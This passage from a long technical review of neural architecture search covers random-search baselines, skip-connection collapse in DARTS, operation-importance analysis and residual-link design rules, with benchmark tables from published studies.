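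The choice of operations made little difference. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave the DARTS cell a poor set of operations, replacing its more efficient convolutions with plain ones of up to 11 × 11 pixels. The average accuracy of 56 random designs from this set was only 0.18 points lower than with the original operations. Changing the number of cells had a larger effect than choosing among random cells. Yang and colleagues concluded that the cell-based layout probably accounts for the good scores.

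The scores are so close together that chance can reorder them. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice, with different seeds. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, and the tau between the two rankings was 0.48. They also compared the rankings with 8 and 20 cells, because DARTS searches with 8 cells and builds its final network with 20. The tau between those rankings was 0.54, and some designs moved 18 places out of 32.

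A tau of 0.48 still means that the two rankings agreed on 74 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some cells in the DARTS space are better than others, but the differences are too small for one training run to measure reliably.

### Randomly wired networks

Most searches restrict the wiring heavily, for example by giving every node in a cell exactly two inputs. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) relaxed these rules and wired networks using three standard methods for generating random graphs. Each node adds up its inputs with learned weights, applies a convolution, and sends the result along all its outgoing edges. Each graph forms one stage of the network, and the full network consists of a few stages in sequence.

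An edge in these networks has almost no weights of its own, so adding edges hardly changes the network's size or the computation it needs. Computation typically varied by only about 2 per cent. The comparison is therefore cleaner than Zoph and Le's removal of skip connections, which also removed weights.

The best generator was the Watts–Strogatz model, which arranges nodes in a ring, links each to its neighbours and then redirects some links at random. Three networks from it scored 79.0 to 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a well-known hand-designed network, scored 77.1 per cent with a similar amount of computation.

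The general pattern of the wiring still affected performance, though the exact graph made little difference. Xie and colleagues found that networks from the same generator scored about the same, while the averages of different generators could differ clearly. Each generator makes some patterns likely and others rare, and the researchers chose the generators, the operation at each node and the division into stages.

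Xie and colleagues attributed the success of random search in ordinary search spaces to the hand-written rules for building a cell, which already favour good networks. A randomly drawn network therefore benefits from much of the designers' work. They concluded that people had only moved from engineering networks to engineering the generators that produce them, and had not automated machine learning.

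### Cases where search beats chance

The 2019 experiments also contain evidence in favour of search. When Yu and colleagues trained ENAS and NAO on the true scores from NAS-Bench-101 instead of scores from shared weights, both improved. The accuracy of the best ENAS design rose from 92.54 to 94.04 per cent, and the chance of ENAS beating ten random draws rose from 7 to 90 per cent. For NAO, that chance rose from 62 to 92 per cent. The search strategies could therefore learn when the scores were reliable, but outside a benchmark table each reliable score requires a full training run.

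In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) objected that the negative results came mostly from small datasets and restricted search spaces, and that poor tuning of the searches might explain some of them. They built a weight-sharing search called TuNAS and tested it on ImageNet in three spaces of increasing size. Every network had to run at about the same speed on phone-class hardware, so a random design could not do better simply by being larger.

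| Designs in the space | One random design (average) | Best of 50 random designs | Best of 250 random designs | TuNAS | Known reference design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^21 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| About 10^28 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| About 10^43 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent. One TuNAS run takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs. Training 250 random designs therefore took roughly ten times as much, yet the best of them was still less accurate than the design TuNAS found. The gap grew from 0.7 percentage points in the smallest search space to 1.7 in the largest. This is good evidence that a search strategy, even one with weight sharing, can find better designs than random sampling.

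The last column shows that TuNAS beat a good, already known design in each space by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which limits how much credit the search deserves. In the first space, people had fixed the width of every layer, following widths found by an earlier search that used more compute. In the second, TuNAS had to choose the widths itself. The average random design scored two points lower in the second space than in the first, while TuNAS did no worse. The fixed widths had raised the random baseline in the first space, and part of the knowledge in that hand-made space came from a previous search.

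Yang and colleagues asked for wider search spaces that could produce bad designs as well as good ones. One such space, einspace, was published in 2024 and uses a grammar to build networks from basic operations. Jeong and colleagues collected earlier results for it on seven classification tasks. The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Task | DARTS space: random search | einspace: one random design | einspace: random search | einspace: evolution from scratch | einspace: evolution from ResNet-18 |
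|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 2.93 | 89.87 | 33.00 | 16.13 | 2.46 |
| Language | 9.88 | 64.74 | 12.99 | 11.88 | 3.16 |
| MultNIST | 3.45 | 81.13 | 33.91 | 6.28 | 3.63 |
| CIFARTile | 9.26 | 74.75 | 69.10 | 69.11 | 39.35 |
| Gutenberg | 52.28 | 80.31 | 60.42 | 63.30 | 45.98 |
| GeoClassing | 4.46 | 75.65 | 30.87 | 39.57 | 4.69 |
| Chesseract | 40.84 | 55.17 | 38.54 | 40.50 | 39.69 |

An average einspace network is close to useless, so a search there has to find networks that are much better than average. Evolution from scratch beat random search on only three of the seven tasks, though by a wide margin on MultNIST and AddNIST. Evolution that started from ResNet-18 beat random search on six, with half as many trials. The wide space also contained better designs for some tasks. On Language, the error of 3.16 per cent is less than a third of what random search reached in the DARTS space.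 But finding such designs required starting from a good hand-designed network, which is another way of supplying human knowledge.

### Random baselines for language-model search

By 2026 many searches used a language model to write and revise programs, a technique called code evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) repeated the random-baseline test on these systems. In their simplest baseline, the model writes many programs independently and the best one is kept. In a second, called sequential sampling, the model is given a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors and writes more. Neither baseline uses scores to choose which programs to build on, which is the central step in evolution.

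They compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, on nine mathematical problems. The goal in each problem is to find numbers that make some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the total radius of 26 circles packed into a square. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These counts are rough because they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem to limit the cost.

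Changes outside the search mattered more than the search itself. For the uncertainty inequality problem, the best bound before code evolution was 0.3523, and every method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

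The results were less consistent in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours to build a model. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six of ten. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so seeing earlier attempts evidently helped.

In another experiment, the methods designed scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model, for answering competition mathematics questions. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower on new questions than on those used to select the scaffolds, and every scaffold found by search did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had selected scaffolds partly because they happened to do well on a small set of questions.

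Programs sampled at random from a language model are a strong baseline because the model has learned from a great deal of existing code. That training favors plausible programs over random strings of code, much as the hand-written rules of the DARTS space restrict sampling to plausible architectures.

Jeong and colleagues scored the language model's starting design in their system, AgentNAS, before a conventional search swapped its modules, which shows how much the search added. The starting design beat the published baselines on 10 of the 17 tasks, and the complete system beat them on 11. The additional task was ECG, a heart-signal task, where the search cut the error measure from 0.31 to 0.27, just below the 0.28 of an expert design.

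Counting wins understates how much the search helped on some tasks. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds on six tasks. The search significantly improved the starting design on three of them, with average gains of 2.2 percentage points on Spherical, 2.0 on Chesseract and 1.3 on CIFARTile. On the other three, it produced no gain on the test data.

They also replaced evolution, their default strategy, with random search over the same modules. The figures below are errors, in per cent except for Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem.

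| Task | Starting design | After random search | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 45.08 | 43.96 | 38.71 |
| NinaPro | 8.35 | 7.28 | 8.04 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CIFARTile | 11.20 | 11.28 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract | 33.84 | 33.51 | 31.39 |

Each strategy won on three tasks. Evolution's wins were larger, but they came from single runs, and when Jeong and colleagues repeated the full procedure, results on those three tasks had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points. The choice of search space made a much bigger difference. On CIFARTile, 160 random trials among the language model's modules gave an error of 11.28 per cent, while 1,000 random trials in einspace gave 69.10 per cent.

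### What a strong random baseline implies

If a search barely beats random sampling, most of the chosen architecture's performance comes from the training recipe, the macro-structure and the rules that define the search space. In the DARTS space, people designed all three.

Architecture may still matter, because the DARTS space already excludes most poor designs and so leaves little variation to measure. The accuracy of its random designs has a standard deviation of 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.84 in NAS-Bench-101, which uses the same images but different design rules and training. Random networks from the einspace search space usually fail altogether.

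Jeong and colleagues tested the importance of architecture more directly. For each of six tasks, they kept the first architecture the language model proposed and let the model adjust only the training recipe for 160 trials. On CIFARTile, the error fell from 69.64 to 57.23 per cent. When the model could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11.20 per cent over the same number of trials. Architecture made the larger difference on five of the six tasks. The exception was Language, where the first proposal was already excellent.

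This result is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. Yang and colleagues compared designs already restricted by the same narrow rules, and among those the recipe determines performance. Jeong and colleagues started from a single untested proposal and could replace it with a different kind of network.

Designing a good search space doesn't require understanding why it is good. The designers may have collected what had worked before, including the results of older searches, as with the layer widths in the smallest TuNAS space. The DARTS space offers carefully chosen convolutions, but replacing them with a crude set of operations lowered performance by only 0.18 points. The choice of operations therefore explains little of the space's success. Finding this out required changing the space itself rather than running another search inside it.

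The DARTS cell has a published error of 2.76 per cent, which is an accuracy of 97.24 per cent, while the average random cell scores 97.03. Its particular wiring therefore accounts for only about 0.2 points. The larger question is why almost any cell from that space, trained with that recipe, classifies about 97 per cent of the images correctly.

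## What searched architectures have in common

Comparing the cells that different searches selected can help explain why the designs work. If methods that work differently keep selecting the same feature, that feature may be what makes the cells good. But many of these methods score candidates in similar ways, so a shared feature could raise the score during the search and do little for the finished network. Both kinds of feature appear in the DARTS space and related search spaces.

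### Wide and shallow cells

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compares the wiring of normal cells from five popular methods, ignoring the operations: DARTS, ENAS, NASNet, AmoebaNet and SNAS. A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. Its width is the sum of the widths of its intermediate nodes. A node counts in full if both its incoming edges come from the cell's inputs, half if one does, and not at all if neither does.

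In the DARTS cell, three of the four intermediate nodes take both their edges from the inputs, and the fourth takes one of its two from them. If every node has width c, the cell has width 3.5c and depth 3. The widest possible cell of this size has width 4c and depth 2, while a chain-like one can have width 1.5c and depth 5. Of the 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to wire a DARTS cell, only 13, or about 7 per cent, give a width of at least 3.5c.

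Shu and colleagues concluded that popular methods tend to produce the widest and shallowest cells in their search spaces. The AmoebaNet cell, found by evolutionary search, fits this pattern less well. It has five intermediate nodes and a width of 4c out of a possible 5c, but its depth of 4 is midway between the minimum of 2 and the maximum of 6.

Researchers randomly rewired the DARTS cell without changing its operations, then trained the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original cell trained fastest and most steadily, and the variants trained more slowly the narrower and deeper they were. With a learning rate ten times the default, one of the narrower variants failed to train at all. When the researchers instead kept the wiring and replaced the operations at random, training speed hardly changed. Together, these interventions are good evidence that the cell's training speed comes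 from its wiring.

Learning speed matters because searches usually score candidates long before training has finished. DARTS and ENAS alternate between updating the weights and the architecture, and the search behind AmoebaNet trained each candidate for only a few epochs. A cell that learns quickly scores higher this early, even if a slower one would later overtake it.

### Why wide cells train quickly

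Shu and colleagues explained the speed with a known bound on stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Let f(w) be the loss at weights w, f\* its minimum, γ_k the learning rate at step k, and H the sum of the learning rates over all N steps. If every γ_k is below 1/L, and w_R is the set of weights at a step picked at random in proportion to its learning rate, then

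E‖∇f(w_R)‖² ≤ 2(f(w_0) − f\*)/H + (Lσ²/H) Σ γ_k²

The left side is the expected squared size of the gradient, which is near zero once training has settled. L limits how fast the gradient can change from one point to the next, so a smooth loss has a small L. The variance σ² measures how much the gradient differs between batches.

With a constant learning rate γ, H equals Nγ and the right side becomes 2(f(w_0) − f\*)/(Nγ) + Lσ²γ. The first term shrinks as training goes on, while the second stays constant and is smaller when the loss is smooth (small L) and the gradients vary little between batches (small σ²). A small L also permits a larger learning rate, which makes the first term shrink faster.

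Shu and colleagues plotted the loss and the gradient variance around the trained weights to see whether wide cells have a smaller L and σ². The loss surface became rougher and the gradient noisier as the cells became narrower and deeper. They also analysed a simplified cell in which each operation only multiplies its input by a matrix. In the widest cell, every node applies one matrix to the cell's input. In the narrowest, the fourth node applies four in a row, and the bound on L for the fourth matrix is multiplied by the product of the largest eigenvalues of the first three. If each of these is 2, the bound is eight times as large as in the wide cell. The bound is only an upper limit for a cell without non-linear functions, so a narrow cell can be much rougher but doesn't have to be.

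The explanation includes a mechanism and resembles the one Santurkar and colleagues gave for batch normalization, but it accounts only for training speed. Shu and colleagues also trained each of the five cells to convergence alongside 13 randomly rewired variants. For every cell except AmoebaNet's, some variants were more accurate than the original. They then rewired all five cells into the widest and shallowest form their search spaces allow. The table gives test errors in per cent before and after this change. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

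| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
| ENAS | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

In all five cases, the rewired cells did better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet. They did worse on CIFAR-10 in four cases, but changing the random seed can produce differences that large. Wide, shallow wiring therefore has no consistent effect on accuracy. It explains why the searches selected these cells but does little to explain why the cells classify images well.

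### Collapse into skip connections

A similar bias can ruin a search. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on smaller versions of its search space, which should have been easier. In one version, each edge could hold only a skip connection or a 3 × 3 separable convolution, which filters each channel of the image separately before combining them. These were the two most common operations in Liu and colleagues' published cells. DARTS put skip connections on almost every edge, and the resulting networks performed poorly.

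In another version, DARTS had to choose between the convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. It chose noise for five of the normal cell's eight edges. This is clearly not a discovery about images, but the search reached it by the same procedure as its better cells.

Zela and colleagues also built a space of only 81 architectures and trained them all, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to it but moved to worse designs from about epoch 40. Meanwhile, the supernet's validation error, which the search is supposed to reduce, did not rise.

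Zela and colleagues connected the failures of DARTS to the curvature of the validation loss as a function of the architecture weights α. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Across 24 architectures from one of the small search spaces, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. A possible reason is that DARTS ends by reducing each edge's mixture to a single operation. This change lowers accuracy only slightly when the loss surface is flat, but can lower it a lot when the surface is sharply curved. Zela and colleagues measured the change in accuracy and found no large drops where curvature was low.

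Stopping the search in response to a rapid rise in the eigenvalue reduced the average error on CIFAR-10 from 4.66 to 3.05 per cent in one space and from 6.95 to 4.17 per cent in the space with noise. Curvature may still be a sign of the problem rather than its cause, since stopping early also leaves less time for skip connections to take over. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports runs with seven random seeds in which no obvious collapse occurred, and argues that the curvature criterion rejects some good designs.

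In *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in how fast networks train. The survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes this as the first in-depth theoretical analysis of the problem. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with a squared-error loss, each training step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4, where η is the learning rate. The rate λ depends on the mixing weights of skip connections along the paths through a cell, but on the mixing weights of convolutions only at the last step of each path. Larger weights on skip connections therefore make the loss fall faster.

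The validation images come from the same source as the training images, so the validation loss falls faster too, and the update to α increases those weights further. Since the mixing weights on an edge add up to 1, the convolutions' weights fall as the skip connections' weights rise. Zhou and colleagues checked the first step by building cells from convolutions and replacing 0, 37.5 or 62.5 per cent of them with skip connections. The more they replaced, the faster the networks trained. They also proved that a shallow cell converges faster than a deep one under the same assumptions, which agrees with Shu and colleagues' observations.

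*DARTS-* (2020) tries to remove this advantage by adding an extra skip connection between every two nodes and gradually weakening it during the search. The extra connection helps the supernet train, so the candidate skip connection no longer gets credit for doing so.

### What the architecture weights measure

A large α in a finished DARTS search does not reliably mark an important operation. In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) took a trained supernet, reduced one edge to a single operation, trained the rest until it settled again, and recorded the accuracy. Repeating this for each operation on an edge shows which one gives the supernet the highest accuracy. In the space with only skip connections and separable convolutions, α was larger for the skip connection on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave higher accuracy on half of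 them.

Their explanation starts from the observation that successive layers in a network with residual links refine one estimate instead of each computing something new. They checked whether a DARTS supernet works this way by swapping two edges in every cell after training. Accuracy fell only from 88.4 to 81.1 per cent. Swapping layers reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 93.9 to 83.2 per cent. In VGG, a network without skip connections, it reduced accuracy from 92.7 to 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

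Now take an edge with two candidates. Its input is x, the convolution turns x into o(x), and the edge outputs θ_conv·o(x) + θ_skip·x, where the two mixing weights add up to 1. Let m\* be the ideal estimate that all the edges are approaching. The weights that minimise the variance of the edge's error are

θ_conv = [Var(x − m\*) − C]/Z and θ_skip = [Var(o(x) − m\*) − C]/Z

where C is the covariance of the two errors and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Each candidate's weight grows with the other's error. For example, if the errors are uncorrelated and have variance 1 for x and 3 for o(x), the skip connection gets a weight of 0.75 and the convolution 0.25.

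The input x is usually closer to m\* than o(x) is, because x is the complete output of earlier edges, while o(x) is the output of one convolution. But x is close to m\* partly because of the convolutions on those earlier edges. When DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on every edge, it removes the convolutions that helped give the skip connections their large weights. Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between the skip and convolution weights widened as the supernet became more accurate, so a better-trained supernet gives a more misleading α.

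They proposed selecting operations by removal instead. The program goes through the edges in random order and, for each edge, deletes the operations one at a time. It keeps the operation whose deletion lowers validation accuracy the most, then trains the supernet briefly before moving to the next edge. The table compares this method with ordinary DARTS and with the early stopping of Zela and colleagues, in per cent error on CIFAR-10.

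| Choices on each edge | DARTS | Early stopping | Selection by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84 | 3.01 | 3.50 |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.85 | 3.26 | 2.79 |
| Convolution, skip connection or zero | 3.34 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20 | 3.71 | 2.64 |

In the full DARTS space, selection by removal lowered the average error from 3.00 to 2.61 per cent. The extra training between edges could have caused this, so Wang and colleagues added the same training to ordinary selection by α. That lowered the error only to 2.85 per cent, so more than half of the gain came from the new selection rule. When they trained supernets with all the values of α fixed and equal, selection by removal still reached 2.87 per cent in the DARTS space, and did better on NAS-Bench-201 than it had with learned values.

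This is stronger evidence than the correlation with curvature, because Wang and colleagues kept the trained supernet and changed only how they selected a design from it. Much of the collapse therefore came from treating α as a measure of importance. The α values looked like an explanation of the search's choices, but they were wrong about half the edges in a space with only two operations.

### Measuring the importance of an operation

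Both the wide wiring and the surplus of skip connections come from how searches score candidates. Finding features that matter to the finished network requires looking at fully trained designs from many different searches. Wan, Ru and colleagues did this in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2022), using the data behind NAS-Bench-301, more than 50,000 trained DARTS architectures from random sampling and more than ten search methods. Studying this space is useful because many search methods are tested in it. Of 24 papers on new search methods that they collected from three major conferences in 2020 and 2021, 19 reported results in the DARTS space or close relatives, and 14 reported no others.

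They concentrated on the best 5 per cent of the architectures and gave every operation in them a score, the operation importance. For operation o on edge e of cell a, it is

OI(a, e, o) = (1/|N|) Σ y(b) − y(a), summed over all cells b in N

Here y is a cell's accuracy and N is the set of neighbours of cell a, the cells that differ from it only on edge e. A neighbour has either a different operation on that edge or the same operation with one end attached to a different node. If a cell is 94.6 per cent accurate and its neighbours average 94.1, the importance is −0.5 points, so changing the operation usually lowers accuracy. A value near zero means that the choice hardly affects accuracy. Wan and colleagues counted an operation as important if its value was more than 0.1 points above or below zero, a threshold roughly equal to the noise between training runs.

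Training every neighbouring architecture would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers used accuracies predicted by the NAS-Bench-301 surrogate. The resulting importance scores depended on how good the surrogate was, so they checked them by real training. They drew 30 architectures from the top 5 per cent, each with 16 operations across its two cells, and disabled the operations one after another, training the network from scratch each time. When they started with the least important operations, they had to disable six on average before accuracy fell significantly. Disabling the two most important operations reduced accuracy as much as disabling almost half of the 16 starting from the least important, and some networks then failed to train at all.

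Much of a good cell can therefore be removed without measurable loss. The reduction cell matters least. In another 30 architectures, Wan and colleagues replaced the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell and found no significant change in accuracy, whereas replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell lowered accuracy. Searching for a separate reduction cell appears to gain nothing, even though it multiplies the number of possible architectures by about 10^9.

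Four of the seven operations, the pooling operations and the dilated convolutions (whose filters skip over pixels), were also nearly useless. They were rarely important where they occurred, and good normal cells consisted mostly of skip connections and the two separable convolutions (3 × 3 and 5 × 5). The exact position of the convolutions made little difference, but moving a skip connection could change accuracy considerably in either direction.

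### The residual link

An importance score covers one operation at a time, so it can't show which combinations matter. Wan and colleagues therefore turned each of the best cells into a graph, deleted the unimportant operations, and ran an algorithm that finds subgraphs occurring in at least 5 per cent of the graphs. Because simple subgraphs occur often by chance, they also picked the same number of edges at random from each cell and ranked the subgraphs by how much more often they appeared among the important edges than among the random ones.

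Almost all the highest-ranked subgraphs combined a residual link with one or more separable convolutions. A skip connection from one or both of the cell's inputs formed the link by joining the output of another operation. Such links appeared in 98.5 per cent of the best architectures, but would appear in only about half of randomly drawn ones. Skip connections elsewhere in the cell had little or no benefit.

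Although 98.5 per cent of good cells have a residual link, a cell with the link is not necessarily good. If half of all cells have the link and 5 per cent of all cells count as top cells, then about 10 per cent of cells with the link are top cells, compared with 0.15 per cent of those without it. This estimate is rough because searches produced most of the benchmark's architectures and random sampling produced only some. But it suggests that the link is nearly necessary for a top cell and far from sufficient.

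The worst 5 per cent of architectures support the same reading. They used a lot of pooling, none of their characteristic subgraphs included a separable convolution, and their skip connections were mostly harmful. Skip connections are therefore worth adding only if the cell also has convolutions for them to bypass.

### Random cells under two rules

Wan and colleagues then turned the pattern into two rules for sampling random cells. The first rule connects both inputs to the first intermediate node with skip connections. One of those inputs is the output of the previous cell, which has already processed the other, so their sum forms a residual link. The second rule fills every remaining position with a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 separable convolution. The rest of the wiring is random, and the same rules apply to normal and reduction cells.

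Wan and colleagues drew 100 architectures under these rules. The surrogate predicted an average test error of 5.24 per cent, and fewer than 1 per cent of the architectures in the benchmark's training set had a lower error. The worst of the 100, at 5.46 per cent, would still have been in about the best 5 per cent of that set. These errors are higher than the original DARTS network's 2.76 per cent because the benchmark uses 8 cells and 100 epochs instead of 20 cells and 600 epochs. To check the surrogate's predictions, they trained 30 of the 100 networks, and the true errors also fell within a narrow range.

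At full size, two of the random designs had error rates of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine published cells, retrained with the same recipe, ranged from 2.27% to 2.92%. On ImageNet, the two random designs had error rates of 24.4% and 23.9%. The best published cell in the comparison had an error rate of 24.0%, although its search had used ImageNet directly.

In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues changed the nine published cells as little as possible to make them fit the rules. They replaced operations that the second rule excludes, added missing residual links, replaced other skip connections with convolutions, and used the normal cell in place of the reduction cell. They left the wiring unchanged. The errors are in per cent on CIFAR-10, and the last column counts the changes to the normal cell.

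| Search method | Published cell | Edited cell | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 2.44 | 2.36 | 1 |
| BANANAS | 2.39 | 2.42 | 1 |
| DrNAS | 2.27 | 2.31 | 1 |
| GAEA | 2.31 | 2.18 | 0 |
| NAS-BOWL | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2 |
| NoisyDARTS | 2.57 | 2.42 | 4 |
| DARTS, selection by removal | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2 |
| SDARTS, selection by removal | 2.46 | 2.36 | 4 |
| SGAS, selection by removal | 2.92 | 2.48 | 3 |

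Six of the nine edited cells improved, and the other three got worse by at most 0.04 points. If the edits made no difference, six or more would still improve about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that editing helps. It is much stronger evidence that editing does no harm. The nine searches had produced different-looking cells, but most of what distinguished them could be removed or standardised with little or no loss.

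The random designs may outperform DARTS partly because their networks are larger. The edits often replace pooling and skip connections, which have no weights, with convolutions, which do. On ImageNet the two random designs had 5.7 million weights each, while the DARTS network had 4.7 million. The best published cell had 5.6 million, so comparing the random designs with it is fair.

### Rules in other search spaces

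NAS-Bench-201 allows a cleaner check, since its table covers every cell in its search space. A cell there can form a residual link only through a skip connection on the edge from its input to its output. Wan and colleagues drew 50 random cells with this skip connection, 50 with only convolutions on the other edges, and 50 with both. The skip connection alone made no significant difference, but cells that met both conditions scored close to the best in the table. The best cell on each of the three image datasets also met both conditions.

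With the skip connection in place, each of the other five edges can be one of two convolutions, so only 2^5 = 32 of the 15,625 cells (about 0.2 per cent) satisfy both rules. These 32 include the best cell for each of the three datasets.

Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, found the same pattern in the best cells in NAS-Bench-201. Most had a skip connection from input to output and convolutions on particular other edges. Yet when they averaged over all the cells in the benchmark, a 3 × 3 convolution was the best choice on every edge, including the one from input to output. The average is misleading because a skip connection is valuable only when the rest of the cell consists of convolutions, which is not the case in most cells.

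Lopes and colleagues also examined TransNAS-Bench-101, which has 4,096 cells trained on seven vision tasks. Convolutions had the best average on six of them, including classifying scenes and solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. On the seventh, autoencoding, where the network has to reproduce its input, skip connections did best in every position. Skip connections may suit this task because they pass the signal unchanged, but the study did not test this explanation.

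### Motifs inside the search

People found all these patterns by analysing searches after they had finished. In *Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels*, Ru, Wan and colleagues (2020) tried to make the search itself produce such patterns. Their method, NAS-BOWL, describes a cell by counting its motifs, which are small patterns of connected operations. It labels each node with the name of its operation, then adds the labels of the node's neighbours, so "convolution" might become "convolution fed by the input". It can repeat this step to cover larger patterns.

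NAS-BOWL is a form of Bayesian optimisation whose surrogate model predicts accuracy from these motif counts. The derivative of that prediction with respect to a count gives the predicted change in accuracy as the motif becomes more frequent. Ru and colleagues averaged this derivative over the cells that contain the motif and divided by its standard deviation, so that motifs with erratic effects rank lower.

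They fitted the surrogate to 300 cells from NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10, picked out the best and worst motifs, and drew 1,000 other cells. Cells with a good motif tended to score higher and those with a bad one lower, and the same motifs predicted accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. A search on a new dataset began with better designs when it accepted only candidates with at least one of the good motifs from the old one. In the larger DARTS space, they only had the resources to check the motifs on the cells they had used to fit the surrogate, so this check did not test prediction.

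NAS-BOWL passed the prediction test in the small space and a transfer test that was easy because the three datasets are closely related. It didn't include an intervention, and the derivative describes the surrogate, so a motif could score high merely because it tends to accompany something useful. One of the good motifs in the DARTS space combined parallel convolutions with a skip connection, much like the pattern that Wan and colleagues later tested by editing cells. In that case, the method seems to have identified roughly what mattered.

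### An old pattern in new cells

The two rules meet most of the requirements for a design rule. They are short, a person can apply them without a computer, and they correctly predicted that cells no one had trained would do well. Removing important operations lowered accuracy and standardising the rest didn't, so the rules also pass the intervention test within the DARTS space, apart from the question of size. It is less certain that they transfer. They worked on ImageNet and in NAS-Bench-201, where the cells have much the same structure, but the preference for convolutions failed on autoencoding.

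It is still unclear why residual links help. Wan and colleagues suggest that they help the finished network generalise as well as helping the supernet train. Their networks do benefit from the links when trained from scratch, so the benefit isn't limited to the supernet. But the links could lower test error after 100 epochs by making the finished network easier to train, by improving generalisation, or both.

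Human designers were already using these features. ResNet was built on residual links, and Xception, another hand-designed network, combined them with separable convolutions. Wan and colleagues therefore doubt that the DARTS space, which contains 10^18 architectures, includes good designs that are truly new, though they don't rule it out. Their doubt is reasonable, because people supplied the operations and the macro-structure, and more than ten search methods then arrived at a combination that people already used.

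Still, confirming an old pattern in this way adds information. All seven candidate operations in DARTS had already worked well in hand-designed networks, so nobody could have known from that record alone which four to drop. Wan and colleagues think that pooling is redundant inside the cells because the macro-structure already includes it between them. If so, pooling inside the cells should no longer be redundant in a network without that outer pooling, a prediction someone could test.

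The analysis also takes little enough computation to repeat elsewhere. Wan and colleagues recovered most of their findings with a surrogate fitted to 200 architectures instead of more than 50,000, although they used accuracies predicted by NAS-Bench-301 rather than training those 200 themselves. In many searches, researchers already train or score that many candidates but report only the best.

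## Sampling whole populations of networks to find design rules

Wan and colleagues drew their rules for DARTS cells from networks that earlier searches had trained for another purpose, but researchers can also sample networks specifically to find design rules. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) argued that ordinary architecture search returns one network tuned to one setting, such as a particular chip, and so reveals no principles that people could apply elsewhere. They proposed describing a whole population of networks, finding what the good ones share, and narrowing the search space accordingly. This produced RegNet, a family of image networks that is the best case for the view that automated trials can yield principles.

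### Comparing populations instead of winners

The statistical method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*. Its main tool is the error distribution function. For n trained networks with errors e₁ to eₙ, it is

F(e) = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ < e]

where 1[eᵢ < e] is 1 if network i has an error below e and 0 otherwise. F(e) is therefore the share of networks with an error below e.

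Suppose five networks from space A have errors of 38, 41, 44, 47 and 55 per cent, and five from space B have errors of 39, 40, 42, 43 and 45 per cent.

| Threshold e (per cent) | F(e) in space A | F(e) in space B |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 42.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 46 | 0.6 | 1 |

Space A contains the best network, but a network from space B is usually better than one from A. The average error is 45 per cent in A and 41.8 per cent in B.

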